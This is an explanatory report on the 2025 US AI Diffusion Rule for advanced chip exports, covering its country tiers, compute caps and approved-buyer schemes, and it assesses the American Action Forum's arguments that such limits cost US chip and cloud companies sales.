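# The American Action Forum's critique of the AI Diffusion Rule

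## What the AI Diffusion Rule required of chip and cloud companies

The AI Diffusion Rule, a US regulation issued in January 2025, required licenses worldwide for exports of advanced AI chips and limited how many most countries could buy. The American Action Forum (AAF), a center-right think tank in Washington, opposes such broad limits, arguing that they reduce US companies' sales and help their foreign rivals.

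### From controls on China to a worldwide rule

An export license is government permission to ship a controlled product to a given buyer or country. The exporter applies, and officials decide under a review policy published in advance. Applications normally succeed under a "presumption of approval" and normally fail under a "presumption of denial." A "license exception" lets the exporter skip the application if the sale meets set conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, runs this system for commercial technology.

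In October 2022 BIS began to require licenses for shipping advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. It wanted to slow China's use of AI in weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance. A year later it extended the chip controls to other countries of concern. It also began to require a license for shipping the chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world the company took delivery.

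*The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, described two ways around these controls. A Chinese company such as Huawei could buy chips through a third company abroad, since most non-Chinese buyers needed no license, or it could rent time on chips in a foreign data center. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave the same problem as a reason for extending the license requirement worldwide. The text of the rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), cited public reporting that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy restricted chips. A license requirement for every destination would let BIS examine any suspicious sale and see where the chips went.

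Besides preventing diversion, BIS wanted the largest clusters of chips, the ones able to train the most advanced models, to be in countries where it saw little risk of theft or misuse. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, a commentary by the law firm Jenner & Block, described the aim as keeping most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries. BIS also meant to use access to chips as leverage. Companies that accepted its security conditions could buy far more chips than those that did not, and governments that gave security assurances could have their country's limit raised. The administration also had a commercial aim, which a White House summary issued with the rule described as having the world's AI run "on American rails".

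BIS acknowledged that the restrictions had drawbacks, because foreign companies would need large quantities of chips for AI's benefits to spread, and US developers might have to build large clusters abroad to keep their lead. It included exceptions and approved-buyer schemes in the rule to try to meet both needs.

### How the rule treated a chip order

BIS set its limits in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing power, so that a limit would not depend on the model of chip. The formula is

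$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{MacTOPS} \times \text{bit length}$$

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions of multiply-and-add calculations per second. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count each of these calculations as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers that the chip multiplies. The worldwide license requirement covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and chips above 1,600 with high enough performance per unit of silicon area. Companies could still export gaming cards and other chips not meant for data centers to most countries without a license.

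Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip, is the usual reference point. It can carry out about 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832, more than three times the threshold. The White House equated the limit for one country, 790 million TPP, with 50,000 advanced chips, which implies a similar figure of 15,800 TPP per chip.

The requirements for an order depended first on the buyer's country. BIS sorted countries into three groups, which lawyers and analysts soon called tiers.

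- **Tier 1** was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand, and in Europe the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland.
- **Tier 3** was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, among them China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.
- **Tier 2** was everyone else, about 150 countries by the count in Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025).

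Buyers in Tier 1 could get chips without a license or a cap on quantity, but they had to certify once that they would not pass the chips to companies from outside Tier 1 or rent them to such companies for training the most advanced models. The White House's description of these sales as free of restrictions was therefore slightly too strong. If a buyer's chips added up to 253 million TPP, about 16,000 H100s, the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. The license exception also depended on ownership, so a data center in Germany with a parent company in Singapore could not use it. The rules for Tier 3 did not change, and BIS kept its presumption of denial for license applications.

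The new limits therefore fell on Tier 2. Gibson Dunn's law firm alert *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025) pointed out that this tier included NATO and European Union members, Israel and Singapore, as well as countries that US officials regard as smuggling risks. In Gibson Dunn's reading, the US government did not think any of these countries' governments had yet adopted chip controls like its own.

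A data center company in Poland, a NATO member in Tier 2, could buy 1,000 H100s under the exception for small orders. The exception allowed each buyer 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or 1,699 H100s at 15,832 TPP each, which the White House summary gave as "roughly 1,700". The limit applied to the buyer's ultimate parent company and counted purchases from all suppliers. The buyer had to certify that it was still within its allowance, and the seller had to send BIS a copy of the certification within 30 days of shipping. The seller also had to sell directly to the buyer, not through a distributor. These chips did not count toward Poland's national limit. The White House expected the overwhelming majority of orders to fall under this exception, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organizations.

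The exception was weak because it relied on the buyer's own statements. CSIS doubted that BIS could tell when a company that had used up its allowance was buying through one that had not.

An order for 20,000 H100s would have needed a license and counted toward Poland's cap. BIS would presume approval until the chips licensed for Poland from 2025 to 2027 reached a total of 790 million TPP. At 15,832 TPP each, that is 49,899 H100s, so this one order would have used two fifths of the cap. Once a country reached its cap, BIS would refuse further applications. Because the cap was set in computing power, it would have allowed only about 25,000 chips twice as powerful as the H100. Chips that had arrived before 2025 did not count, and chips that broke or left the country stopped counting.

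A government could get its country's cap doubled by giving the United States assurances about protecting the chips. The White House said these agreements would align the partner's export controls, clean energy and technology security with American efforts. BIS listed no countries as having given such assurances when it published the rule.

Each license application had to include a purchase order, and the license would generally last one year instead of the usual four. BIS planned to add up the purchase orders and publish how much of each cap remained. CSIS warned that companies would have reason to file early, on unfinished deals, to hold a place in the queue. It also noted that BIS had not explained how it would choose between applications when what remained of a cap could not cover them all.

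### Approved buyers

A Polish company that wanted 75,000 H100s was over the national cap, so its main option was to apply to become a validated end user, a buyer that BIS approves in advance in return for security and reporting commitments. BIS had opened this status to data centers in October 2024, and the new rule split it into two kinds.

A *national* validated end user could have its headquarters anywhere outside Tier 3 and needed separate approval for each country where it planned to operate. Its allowance rose on a published schedule, from 633 million TPP at the start of 2025 to just over 5 billion in 2027. BIS set the schedule so that the largest permitted cluster would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind the size it expected would be needed to train the most advanced models.

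| Limit for Tier 2 | TPP | H100s (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 49,900 |
| Country cap, doubled by government assurances | 1.58 billion | 99,800 |
| National validated end user, first quarter of 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| National validated end user, fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
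| National validated end user, fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 269,900 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 319,900 |

Each company approved as a national validated end user had a separate chip allowance for each country. Several such companies could operate in one country, and none of their chips counted toward the country's cap. By 2027, a single approved company could have held more than six times that cap. The cap of 50,000 chips per country, often used to summarize the whole rule, therefore applied only to larger buyers without special approval. How tightly the rule would have restricted a Tier 2 country depended on how many companies could win that approval.

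The conditions were demanding. An approved company had to:

- have no ties to the military or intelligence services of Tier 3 countries, and no dependence on advanced chips or networking equipment from Tier 3 companies;
- run its data centers to FedRAMP High, a US government standard for protecting sensitive data in the cloud, with an outside assessor attesting to this every year;
- have no windows in the core server areas, and keep either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response;
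- vet everyone with access to the site, and account to BIS for its chips twice a year.

Applicants for national status also had to list their current and potential customers and show they could verify that the chips had not left the country, for instance by timing signals to nearby servers. BIS was unclear about whether national status required an arrangement between the two governments. Its guidelines made the status depend on one, but elsewhere in the rule BIS wrote only that it might seek such assurances.

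### Where cloud companies could put their chips

The second kind, the *universal* validated end user, suited hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google that rent out computing power. Only companies headquartered in Tier 1 could apply. One approval let them build data centers anywhere outside Tier 3, as long as they gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a new site.

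In exchange, a universal validated end user could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power in countries outside Tier 1, and no more than 7 percent in any one of them. An American company with this status also had to keep at least half of its total in the United States. BIS measured these shares by total processing performance (TPP), counting all the advanced chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned. Gibson Dunn found no precedent in US export regulations for this sort of requirement.

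An American company with the equivalent of one million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could have placed at most 250,000 in all Tier 2 countries together and at most 70,000 in any one of them, which is more than the ordinary cap for a whole country. A company with 100,000 chips could have placed only 7,000 in one Tier 2 country, so the largest companies could place the most chips abroad. The limits also tied growth in Tier 2 to growth in Tier 1, because a company needed at least three chips in Tier 1 for every chip in Tier 2.

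Even after approval, a validated end user needed further permission to train the most advanced models outside Tier 1, or to rent out computing power for such training to companies from outside Tier 1. Customers elsewhere in Tier 2 could still run finished models on its chips.

### Model weights

For the first time, BIS also put export controls on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone who steals the weights can use the model without paying to train it. The control applied to unpublished weights of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more calculations, and BIS would presume denial of a license for any recipient headquartered outside Tier 1. Tier 1 companies needed no license to store these weights in Tier 1 countries, or in Tier 2 countries if the facility met set security standards. BIS also claimed authority over models trained abroad with controlled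 chips.

The control on model weights exempted those that a developer had published for anyone to download. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, so the threshold would have risen as open models improved. The rule added no restrictions on selling access to a model over the internet.

### Dates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and published it in the *Federal Register* on January 15. As an interim final rule, it took legal effect at once, with public comment afterwards. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of it, and until January 15, 2026, to meet the strictest security standards for data centers and staff. The docket held 67 comments when the comment period closed (Bureau of Industry and Security 2025). BIS had estimated that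 the rule would add about 800 filings to its paperwork. It did not analyze the effect on small businesses, which the law did not require for a rule issued this way. The compliance date was never enforced because BIS told its enforcement officials not to apply the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

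## What the American Action Forum has argued about AI export controls

AAF, founded in 2009, is a nonprofit research organization that writes mostly about the economy and regulation. Its longtime president, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin, directed the Congressional Budget Office from 2003 to 2005 and advised John McCain's 2008 presidential campaign. US law does not require charities like AAF to publish their donors' names, so its tax filings do not show whether chip or cloud companies pay for any of its work.

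AAF is known in Washington for counting the cost of federal rules. Its RegRodeo project adds up agencies' own estimates of costs and paperwork, going back to 2005. AAF's *The Biden Regulatory Record* put the total cost of the Biden administration's rules at $1.8 trillion. The Trump White House used AAF's figures in *The Economic Benefits of Current Deregulatory Efforts* (2025).

AAF does not seem to have published a text devoted to the AI Diffusion Rule. Its *Compendium of AAF Insights on Artificial Intelligence* lists none, and *The Final Week of Biden* (2025), its report on the week the rule came out, does not name the rule. AAF's views on it come from short policy papers, which AAF calls "insights", on export controls more generally. Angela Luna, a technology policy analyst, wrote the main ones. According to AAF's profile of her, she was previously a Google Public Policy Fellow at the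 Bipartisan Policy Center, another Washington think tank.

### Two bills in 2024

Luna's *AI Export Controls* (2024) assessed two bills meant to close gaps in the controls on China. The Remote Access Security Act would have let BIS require licenses for renting out controlled chips over the internet. The ENFORCE Act would have let BIS require licenses for exporting AI systems that might threaten national security.

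Luna accepted that both bills would probably make it harder for adversaries to build military AI, but objected to their breadth. The ENFORCE Act covered systems that someone "could foreseeably" make dangerous by modifying them. Luna thought this might include face recognition software that banks and airports use, because armies can use it too. Companies might need approval from several agencies while a model was still in development. Universities would need licenses to let foreign students work with controlled chips and models. In 2021, 83 percent of the doctorates that international students earned were in science and engineering.

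Luna recommended controls with well-defined criteria, aimed at uses such as autonomous drones and targeting systems. Alternatively, Congress could "simply block access to the underlying models while allowing companies to offer applications overseas". BIS took a similar approach a few months later with its controls on model weights, which left companies free to sell access to their models over the internet.

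Before Trump's inauguration in January 2025, AAF also published *AI Policy in Transition*, a forecast of the new administration's AI policy. The paper predicted that Trump would tighten export controls on China, and it already described black markets and cloud access as limits on their effectiveness.

### The objections to Tier 2

AAF's fullest criticism of the AI Diffusion Rule is in Luna's *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*, from early 2025, when the rule still stood. Luna was responding mainly to DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese startup had released in January and which rivaled leading American models. She took R1 as evidence that export controls had fallen short, and asked policymakers to reassess whether such controls could keep the United States ahead. She discussed the rule as the latest and widest extension of those controls.

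Luna made three objections, all about Tier 2, the roughly 150 countries that faced the new limits. She expected licensing to add costs and delays that would push customers toward Chinese suppliers. She also warned that Tier 2 governments would soon make important decisions about AI infrastructure, and that if American companies were less able to serve them, China could win those markets and the influence that came with them. Finally, she thought fixed country categories were too rigid for a technology that changes so quickly.

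The complaint about rigidity applies more to the country caps, which BIS had fixed through 2027, than to the allowances for approved companies, which rose about eightfold over the same period. A government could also have its country's cap doubled. Luna did not discuss either provision.

Luna also described the rule as stricter than it was. She wrote that Tier 2 countries could receive chips only through approved data center companies or under individual licenses, omitting the exception for small orders, which the White House had expected to cover most purchases. She also worried that the rule would keep American firms from offering Tier 2 countries "accessible and customizable models", although BIS had exempted published models.

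Luna recommended more investment in research, computing power, talent and data, and no new restrictions on open models. Around March 2025, AAF's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reviewed the public comments on the administration's planned AI strategy and called for a balance between competitiveness and keeping American technology from malicious actors. AAF did not explicitly ask the administration to repeal the rule in either text.

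### After the administration dropped the rule

In August 2025 Jeffrey Westling, AAF's director of technology and innovation policy, repeated the objections to Tier 2 in *Trump's Political Tax on Nvidia Chips to China*. He described the restrictions in the present tense, although the Trump administration had dropped the rule in May. The paper is about the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market to comply with earlier controls. The administration had blocked its sale in April, then allowed it in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

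Westling could see a case for letting Nvidia sell the H20, but he objected to the payment. He argued that officials either had overstated the security risk in April or were now ignoring it to gain leverage. He feared that lawmakers would stop believing real warnings, and he urged Congress to be skeptical about giving the White House more authority.

The AAF newsletter column *AI Leadership Isn't Won by Hiding the Ball* was more favorable to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan, which called for selling allies and partners a full package of American chips, models and software. AAF welcomed this as a shift away from relying on restrictions. It also approved of targeted enforcement, including features that would let officials check a chip's location, and wanted Congress to write the plan into law.

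Luna discussed a later proposal in *The GAIN AI Act in Context*, also published in 2025. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them. BIS would have denied export licenses by default unless the company certified that no US buyer was waiting for the chips. Luna concluded that the bill would not help the startups and universities it was meant for, because their problem was the price of chips, not a lack of supply. She also expected it to reduce chipmakers' foreign sales. Congress left the bill out of the annual defense act, according to a column in Townhall, a conservative opinion site.

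Luna gave the Diffusion Rule two sentences in that paper. She described it as "a three-tiered system to control the global trade of U.S. AI chips". In parentheses she added that the Trump administration had rescinded it, fearing that it "could ultimately hinder U.S. innovation and leadership". Those concerns are the administration's, and Luna did not add a judgment of her own. She did write that the GAIN AI Act brought "the same tradeoffs" as earlier proposals to manage the spread of chips, which suggests that her criticism of the bill applied to the rule as well. (The paper also dates the limits on selling A100 and H100 chips to China to Trump's first term. Luna had correctly given the year as 2022 in *Sustaining U.S. AI Leadership*.)

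In AAF's clearest recommendation to that point, she wrote that policymakers should "abandon broad restrictions" and keep export controls narrow, based on evidence and limited to clear security threats, while making it easier to build chip factories and data centers in the United States.

### Do the controls work?

These recommendations rest on the view that export controls can slow China's progress in AI but cannot stop it. Luna set out this view most fully in *Beyond Chips*, from mid-2026, where she gave four reasons for it.

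Luna wrote that restricted chips keep reaching China mainly because officials cannot track them at scale. Buyers also hide behind subsidiaries and intermediaries. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* supports her account, citing analysts' estimates that more than a million Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. Nvidia had deliberately weakened these chips, so the figure is less informative about smuggling of its best products.

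But smuggling can also be a reason for stricter controls. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favors them, cites the same smuggling networks in *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime* as grounds for new legislation. The Diffusion Rule was itself partly a response to smuggling. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD 2025) acknowledged that the rule was rigid but urged Washington to issue a new one. To use smuggling as an argument against the rule, AAF would have to show that smugglers could have evaded it as easily as the older controls. AAF did not argue this, though it might have had a case, because the exception for small orders relied on buyers' own statements.

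US controls have historically been stricter than those of Europe and Asia, so foreign companies can make the sales that American ones give up. This point is stronger for chipmaking machines than for AI chips. *Beyond Chips* puts the US share of the value added in chipmaking equipment at 41 percent, and the shares of Europe and Japan at 24 percent each, so Washington cannot cut off that supply alone. For AI chips, Luna cites data showing that Nvidia, Google and Amazon accounted for 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, so a buyer refused American chips had few other suppliers. The Foundation for American Innovation agrees that mismatched rules on equipment help China, and wants allies to tighten theirs.

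Luna's 2025 paper relied heavily on the example of DeepSeek. She wrote that the company had trained R1 using open models and without export-controlled chips. But DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip that BIS left uncontrolled in 2022 and restricted in October 2023. Luna also thought DeepSeek had used Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to give R1 its reasoning ability, when in fact DeepSeek used R1's outputs to improve versions of Qwen and Llama.

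The H800 makes DeepSeek an example of a badly drawn control, as RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) argued in reply to critics of export controls. RAND said DeepSeek had exploited gaps, including smuggling, slow updates that gave companies time to stockpile, and chips sold to China that matched American performance despite the 2022 rules. It wanted those gaps closed and the H20 restricted too.

Chinese developers also say that the controls hurt them. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Leaders at Alibaba and Tencent have publicly described the chip shortage as a major constraint. They may have reasons to exaggerate it, such as explaining why they trail American companies, but their statements are hard to reconcile with the idea that clever engineering has made the chips unnecessary.

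Chinese companies have nonetheless adapted, as AAF said they would. Brookings' *Competing AI Strategies for the US and China* describes how Alibaba and Moonshot AI store their models' numbers in only four bits each, which saves memory and computing power. Some research has found that using very few bits per number makes models worse. *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, refers to a Chinese model from June 2026 that is a harder case for supporters of controls. The model may rival Anthropic's Mythos in cybersecurity, and its developer reportedly trained it on Chinese-made chips. If both claims are true, chip controls did not prevent the kind of capability they were meant to delay.

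During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. Luna argues that the controls delayed the bloc in getting the technology but did not prevent it, though she does not say how long the delay was. Supporters of controls treat the same history as a precedent. For example, the Foundation for American Innovation's *The ENFORCE Act Secures America's AI Leadership in the Race Against China* points out that Washington spent decades denying the Soviet Union sensitive technology.

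AAF concedes more in its conclusion than it seems to, because BIS set out to slow China's military use of AI. If controls slow a rival, they are doing what BIS wanted, and the remaining dispute is whether the delay is worth its cost to American companies.

### From "whether" to "how"

By 2026 Luna had largely accepted this framing. In early 2025 she had asked policymakers to reassess whether the controls were effective, and had treated computing power as one of four ingredients of AI progress, alongside research, talent and data. In *Beyond Chips* she called controls on computing "critical to preserving advantages over adversaries". She reasoned that China already had plenty of data, manufacturing capacity and skilled people, so computing power was one of the few ingredients the United States could still withhold. For her, the central question was "no longer whether to control access to computing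 power, but how".

Her treatment of the Remote Access Security Act changed too. In 2024 she had warned that it would burden universities and slow research. In 2026, after the House had passed a version of the bill, she described it as a way to close gaps and did not repeat the warning. She reviewed three other bills in the same tone:

- the Chip Security Act, which would require better tracking of advanced chips;
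- the MATCH Act, which would press allies to align their rules on chipmaking equipment and stop restricted companies from buying through subsidiaries;
- the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would write limits on selling the best chips to adversaries into law.

Luna did not formally endorse any of them. She called for effective enforcement, robust tracking and coordination with allies, but still listed compliance costs and lost market share among the drawbacks of controls.

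AAF's position shifted less than the change in wording suggests. It had accepted narrow controls since 2024, and these bills mostly concern adversaries and the companies that supply them, not 150 countries at once. Luna's *Beyond Chips* does not mention the Diffusion Rule, so it neither repeats nor withdraws her objections to Tier 2. But she did not object to the AI OVERWATCH Act's provision easing exports to trusted allies that meet strict security conditions, though this resembles BIS's offer of more chips to approved companies in return for security commitments.

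## How export limits could cost chip and cloud companies money

AAF's main economic objections are that licensing takes time and money, and that limits on foreign sales leave chipmakers with less to spend on research while rivals win their customers. Other critics of the AI Diffusion Rule, notably at Brookings, worried more about cloud companies, which would have had less freedom to build abroad. BIS never enforced the rule, so these effects are all forecasts.

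### Paperwork and delay

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected about 800 extra submissions. It estimated that a license application would take 29.6 minutes and a filing under a license exception an average of 1.5 hours. If all 800 had taken 1.5 hours, the total would have been 1,200 hours. BIS did not give a dollar figure, but at $500 an hour for a lawyer, that time would cost $600,000, a trivial sum for the chip industry.

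BIS's estimate of the number of submissions looks too low, at about five for each Tier 2 country. BIS also noted that exporters rarely have to file anything under license exceptions. But the new exception for small orders, which the White House expected most buyers to use, did require filings, including notice to BIS before any shipment of about 200 H100s or more.

BIS also counted only the time companies would spend on forms and records. Approved buyers would probably have spent far more on outside security audits, guards, staff vetting and tracking their chips. Many of these buyers would have been foreign, but American cloud companies that wanted approval would have had to meet similar conditions.

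AAF objected to the cost of licensing in general terms but did not put a dollar figure on this rule. Its regulation tracker relies on agencies' own estimates, and BIS had not given one in dollars. In its report on the week the rule came out, AAF counted 35 rulemakings with a measurable economic impact, which together added $77 billion in costs and 3.2 million hours of paperwork a year. It singled out rules on nicotine, food labels and federal contractors' data.

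The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described the rule as streamlining licensing for both large and small orders. That was plausible for small buyers in certain Tier 2 countries, including several in the Middle East. Exporters had needed a license to sell advanced chips to those countries since October 2023, and the new exception would have let small buyers there skip the application. Exporters had not needed a license to sell these chips to Poland, so the rule only added steps for buyers there.

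Delays could have cost companies more than filling out the forms. A company that has built a data center and contracted for electricity loses money every month it waits for chips. AAF expected such delays but did not estimate their length or cost.

### How much a cap could have blocked

AAF's argument is mostly about lost sales. If an export limit blocks an American company's sale, a foreign supplier can make it instead, leaving the American company with less money to develop its next chip. AAF wrote that chipmakers depend on worldwide revenue to cover the billions of dollars each new generation costs. Brookings made a similar argument about the Diffusion Rule itself, saying that strong foreign sales pay for investment at home, which creates jobs, leads to faster chips and funds promising startups.

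Suppose a data center company in a Tier 2 country wanted 60,000 H100s in 2025, and nobody else there had a license. If each chip cost $30,000, a round number assumed for illustration, the order would be worth $1.8 billion.

| Situation | H100s allowed | H100s blocked | Value blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary country cap | 49,899 | 10,101 | $303 million |
| Cap doubled by government assurances | 60,000 | 0 | $0 |
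| Approved as a national validated end user, by June 2025 | 59,973 | 27 | $810,000 |
| Approved as a national validated end user, from July 2025 | 60,000 | 0 | $0 |

The company would have lost a sixth of its order unless it got special approval, and even then it would have had to wait until July for the last 27 chips. The cap would also have mattered less if the demand for 60,000 chips had been spread across many companies. Six of them could have covered the shortfall within a year by buying 1,699 chips each under the exception for small orders.

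If the company had wanted 500,000 chips for a much larger project, the ordinary cap would have blocked 90% of them, worth $13.5 billion. Even with approval, it could have had only about 100,000 by the end of 2025 and 320,000 in 2027. Chipmakers' losses would therefore have depended mostly on a few very large projects and on how readily BIS approved their owners.

A blocked order also doesn't always mean lost revenue. AAF itself described a chip market with long waiting times. While customers are waiting, Nvidia can sell a blocked buyer's chips to the next customer in line. The Tier 2 company might also rent computing power from a Tier 1 data center whose owner would have bought the chips from Nvidia. The argument about lost sales is stronger once supply has caught up with demand.

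### Where AAF's figures come from

AAF gave figures on foreign sales in its paper on the GAIN AI Act, the bill that would have put American chip buyers first. In 2024, Nvidia made 47 percent of its revenue in the United States and 13 percent in China, less than in Singapore or Taiwan. AMD, Nvidia's main American competitor, made 34 percent in the United States and 24 percent in China.

These shares show that both companies depend on foreign customers, but not how much they sell to Tier 2 countries. The Diffusion Rule did not change the controls on China, and Taiwan was in Tier 1. Of the foreign markets AAF named, only Singapore was in Tier 2. Revenue by country can also reflect where customers are billed rather than where they install the chips.

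AAF also gave figures for the sales that foreign rivals might take if American chipmakers withdrew from markets abroad: $21 billion for South Korean companies, $15 billion for EU companies and $14 billion for Taiwanese companies. It used these figures to argue against the GAIN AI Act, not the Diffusion Rule. They match the results of an economic model in *Decoupling Risks*, by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants the government to keep chip export controls to a minimum.

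ITIF modeled a far more drastic policy than either measure, in which American companies stop selling chips of every kind to China. They lose about $77 billion a year, the amount ITIF estimated they earned there in 2024. ITIF then divided that money among other countries in proportion to their existing sales of each type of chip.

| Companies based in | Gain in ITIF's scenario |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
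| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion |

The model covers sensors and simple analog chips as well as processors. More than three quarters of South Korea's gain comes from memory chips, a market its companies already lead.

ITIF called the scenario hypothetical. It has almost no bearing on the Diffusion Rule, which covered only advanced AI chips and did not change the controls on China. ITIF also assumed that the US government would not use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which lets it control foreign goods made with American technology, but BIS used that power in the Diffusion Rule. ITIF's numbers also apply poorly to the GAIN AI Act, because it would not have banned all chip sales to China.

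AAF left out the $9 billion gain for Chinese companies, the figure most relevant to its warning that export limits help China. That gain is about 12 percent of the total, while companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would receive about four fifths. Losing sales to those companies would still hurt American chipmakers, but it would not give China the influence that AAF feared.

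ITIF criticized the Diffusion Rule directly in *Export Controls Chip Away at US AI Leadership* (2025), warning that the caps could isolate American firms and create openings for Chinese competitors. That argument is closer to AAF's than the model is.

The model is more useful for estimating how lost sales would affect research spending. American chip companies spent $56.2 billion on research and development in 2024, or 17.7 percent of their revenue. ITIF assumed that this percentage would stay the same, so losing $77 billion in sales would cut research spending by about $14 billion. On the same assumption, the $303 million of blocked sales in the example would cut it by about $54 million, or 0.1 percent of the industry's total. If twenty countries each had the same shortfall, the cut would be about $1.1 billion, or 2 percent.

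ITIF considered its assumption conservative because companies usually reduce the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls. But a very profitable company can protect its research budget by accepting lower profits. AAF did not say which response it expected from Nvidia, whose choice would matter most for AI chips.

### Whether rivals could have filled the gap

South Korean or Taiwanese companies could not simply have taken over the blocked orders. BIS extended its license requirement to advanced chips made anywhere in the world with certain American technology, software or equipment. Licensed sales of these chips would have counted toward the same country caps as Nvidia's. To avoid the caps, a foreign company would have had to sell weaker chips or make advanced ones without the controlled American technology.

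Brookings expected countries to try the second option. It said Brazil, India, Israel and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) could invest in computing supplies not subject to US rules, and thought some would form closer technology ties with China. But new supply chains for advanced chips take years to build, so China's existing producers were the more immediate competition.

In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis for CSIS, Harithas (2025) concluded that Huawei and other Chinese companies could not replace Nvidia in the short term. That fits the data in AAF's *Beyond Chips*, in which American companies had 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 and Huawei had a small but growing share.

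Alibaba and Tencent have complained of a chip shortage in China itself, which also suggests that Huawei had few chips to export. Huawei would probably have struggled to replace American chips across Tier 2 before the end of 2027, the last year for which BIS had set caps. It might still have won individual contracts, since a determined supplier could fill a shortfall as small as 10,000 H100s.

The Trump administration worried about the longer term. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness of U.S. AI Chipmakers* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, who wanted to judge each export control by whether it helped American technology dominate the world. Sacks imagined that in five years developing countries might be using Huawei's computing systems and DeepSeek's models. A country that builds its data centers and software around one supplier may find it expensive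 to switch, so even a few early contracts could affect later sales.

Huawei's small share in 2025 does not rule that out. But BIS planned annual reviews of the limits for later years and could have raised them if Huawei had started to win large orders. The long-term argument depends partly on whether officials would have reacted in time, a question related to AAF's complaint that the rule was too rigid.

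### Why Nvidia's later revenue is not a test

Nvidia's revenue has grown rapidly since early 2025, but the company never had to sell under the caps. Its growth therefore isn't evidence that the caps would have been harmless, and it doesn't show how much Nvidia gained when the administration dropped the rule.

Other policies changed Nvidia's sales over the same period. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025) points out that the administration reversed its chip export policy several times, including on H20 sales to China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to sell China more powerful chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case. The bureau has also announced that the UAE's government and certain companies there may receive advanced chips without a license. The UAE was a Tier 2 country under the Diffusion Rule.

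Total revenue would be a poor measure of the rule's cost to companies even if BIS had enforced it. A company can double its revenue and still lose orders that would have made it grow faster. A better test would compare orders from countries that had reached their caps with orders from similar countries that had not, but no country ever reached its cap.

### Cloud companies' freedom to build abroad

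AAF has said much less about where cloud companies can build. Its paper on the GAIN AI Act discusses hyperscalers mainly as the buyers of most advanced American chips. Brookings made the more detailed argument about the limits on universal validated end users, which could put at most 25 percent of their AI computing power outside Tier 1 and at most 7 percent in any one Tier 2 country.

Brookings predicted that each company would concentrate on three large markets, such as India and Brazil. Three countries at 7 percent each would use up 21 of the 25 percent, leaving 4 percent for the rest of Tier 2. Even the favored countries might not get all the computing power they wanted. Brookings expected this to shrink the world market for American chips dramatically.

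That prediction depends on how much computing power the companies would otherwise have placed in Tier 2, which Brookings did not estimate. A company planning to place 15 percent there, spread over several countries, could have kept its plans. If a company reached the limit and built the same data center in the United States instead, Nvidia would still have sold the chips. Nvidia would have lost sales only if the company canceled or shrank the project, perhaps because it could not find enough electricity in the United States.

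Brookings also left out other routes into Tier 2, such as licenses under the country cap and the exception for small orders. A hyperscaler could instead have applied for national status in a given country, which would have allowed it about 320,000 H100s there by 2027. Seven percent of a company's H100s would have reached that number only if it had about 4.6 million in total.

American hyperscalers might even have gained from the rule. Universal status would have let them build in many countries with one approval, while a Brazilian cloud company would have needed a separate approval for each. Brookings expected the shortage of chips to raise prices, which would help companies with universal status and hurt their competitors. It also warned that the approved companies would grow close to their regulators and lobby to keep their privileges.

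Hyperscalers' advantage over local companies would have had limits. A hyperscaler with one million H100s could have placed 70,000 of them in Brazil, while a local company with national status could have had about 100,000 there by the end of 2025. But a local company without that status would have had to share the country cap with everyone else.

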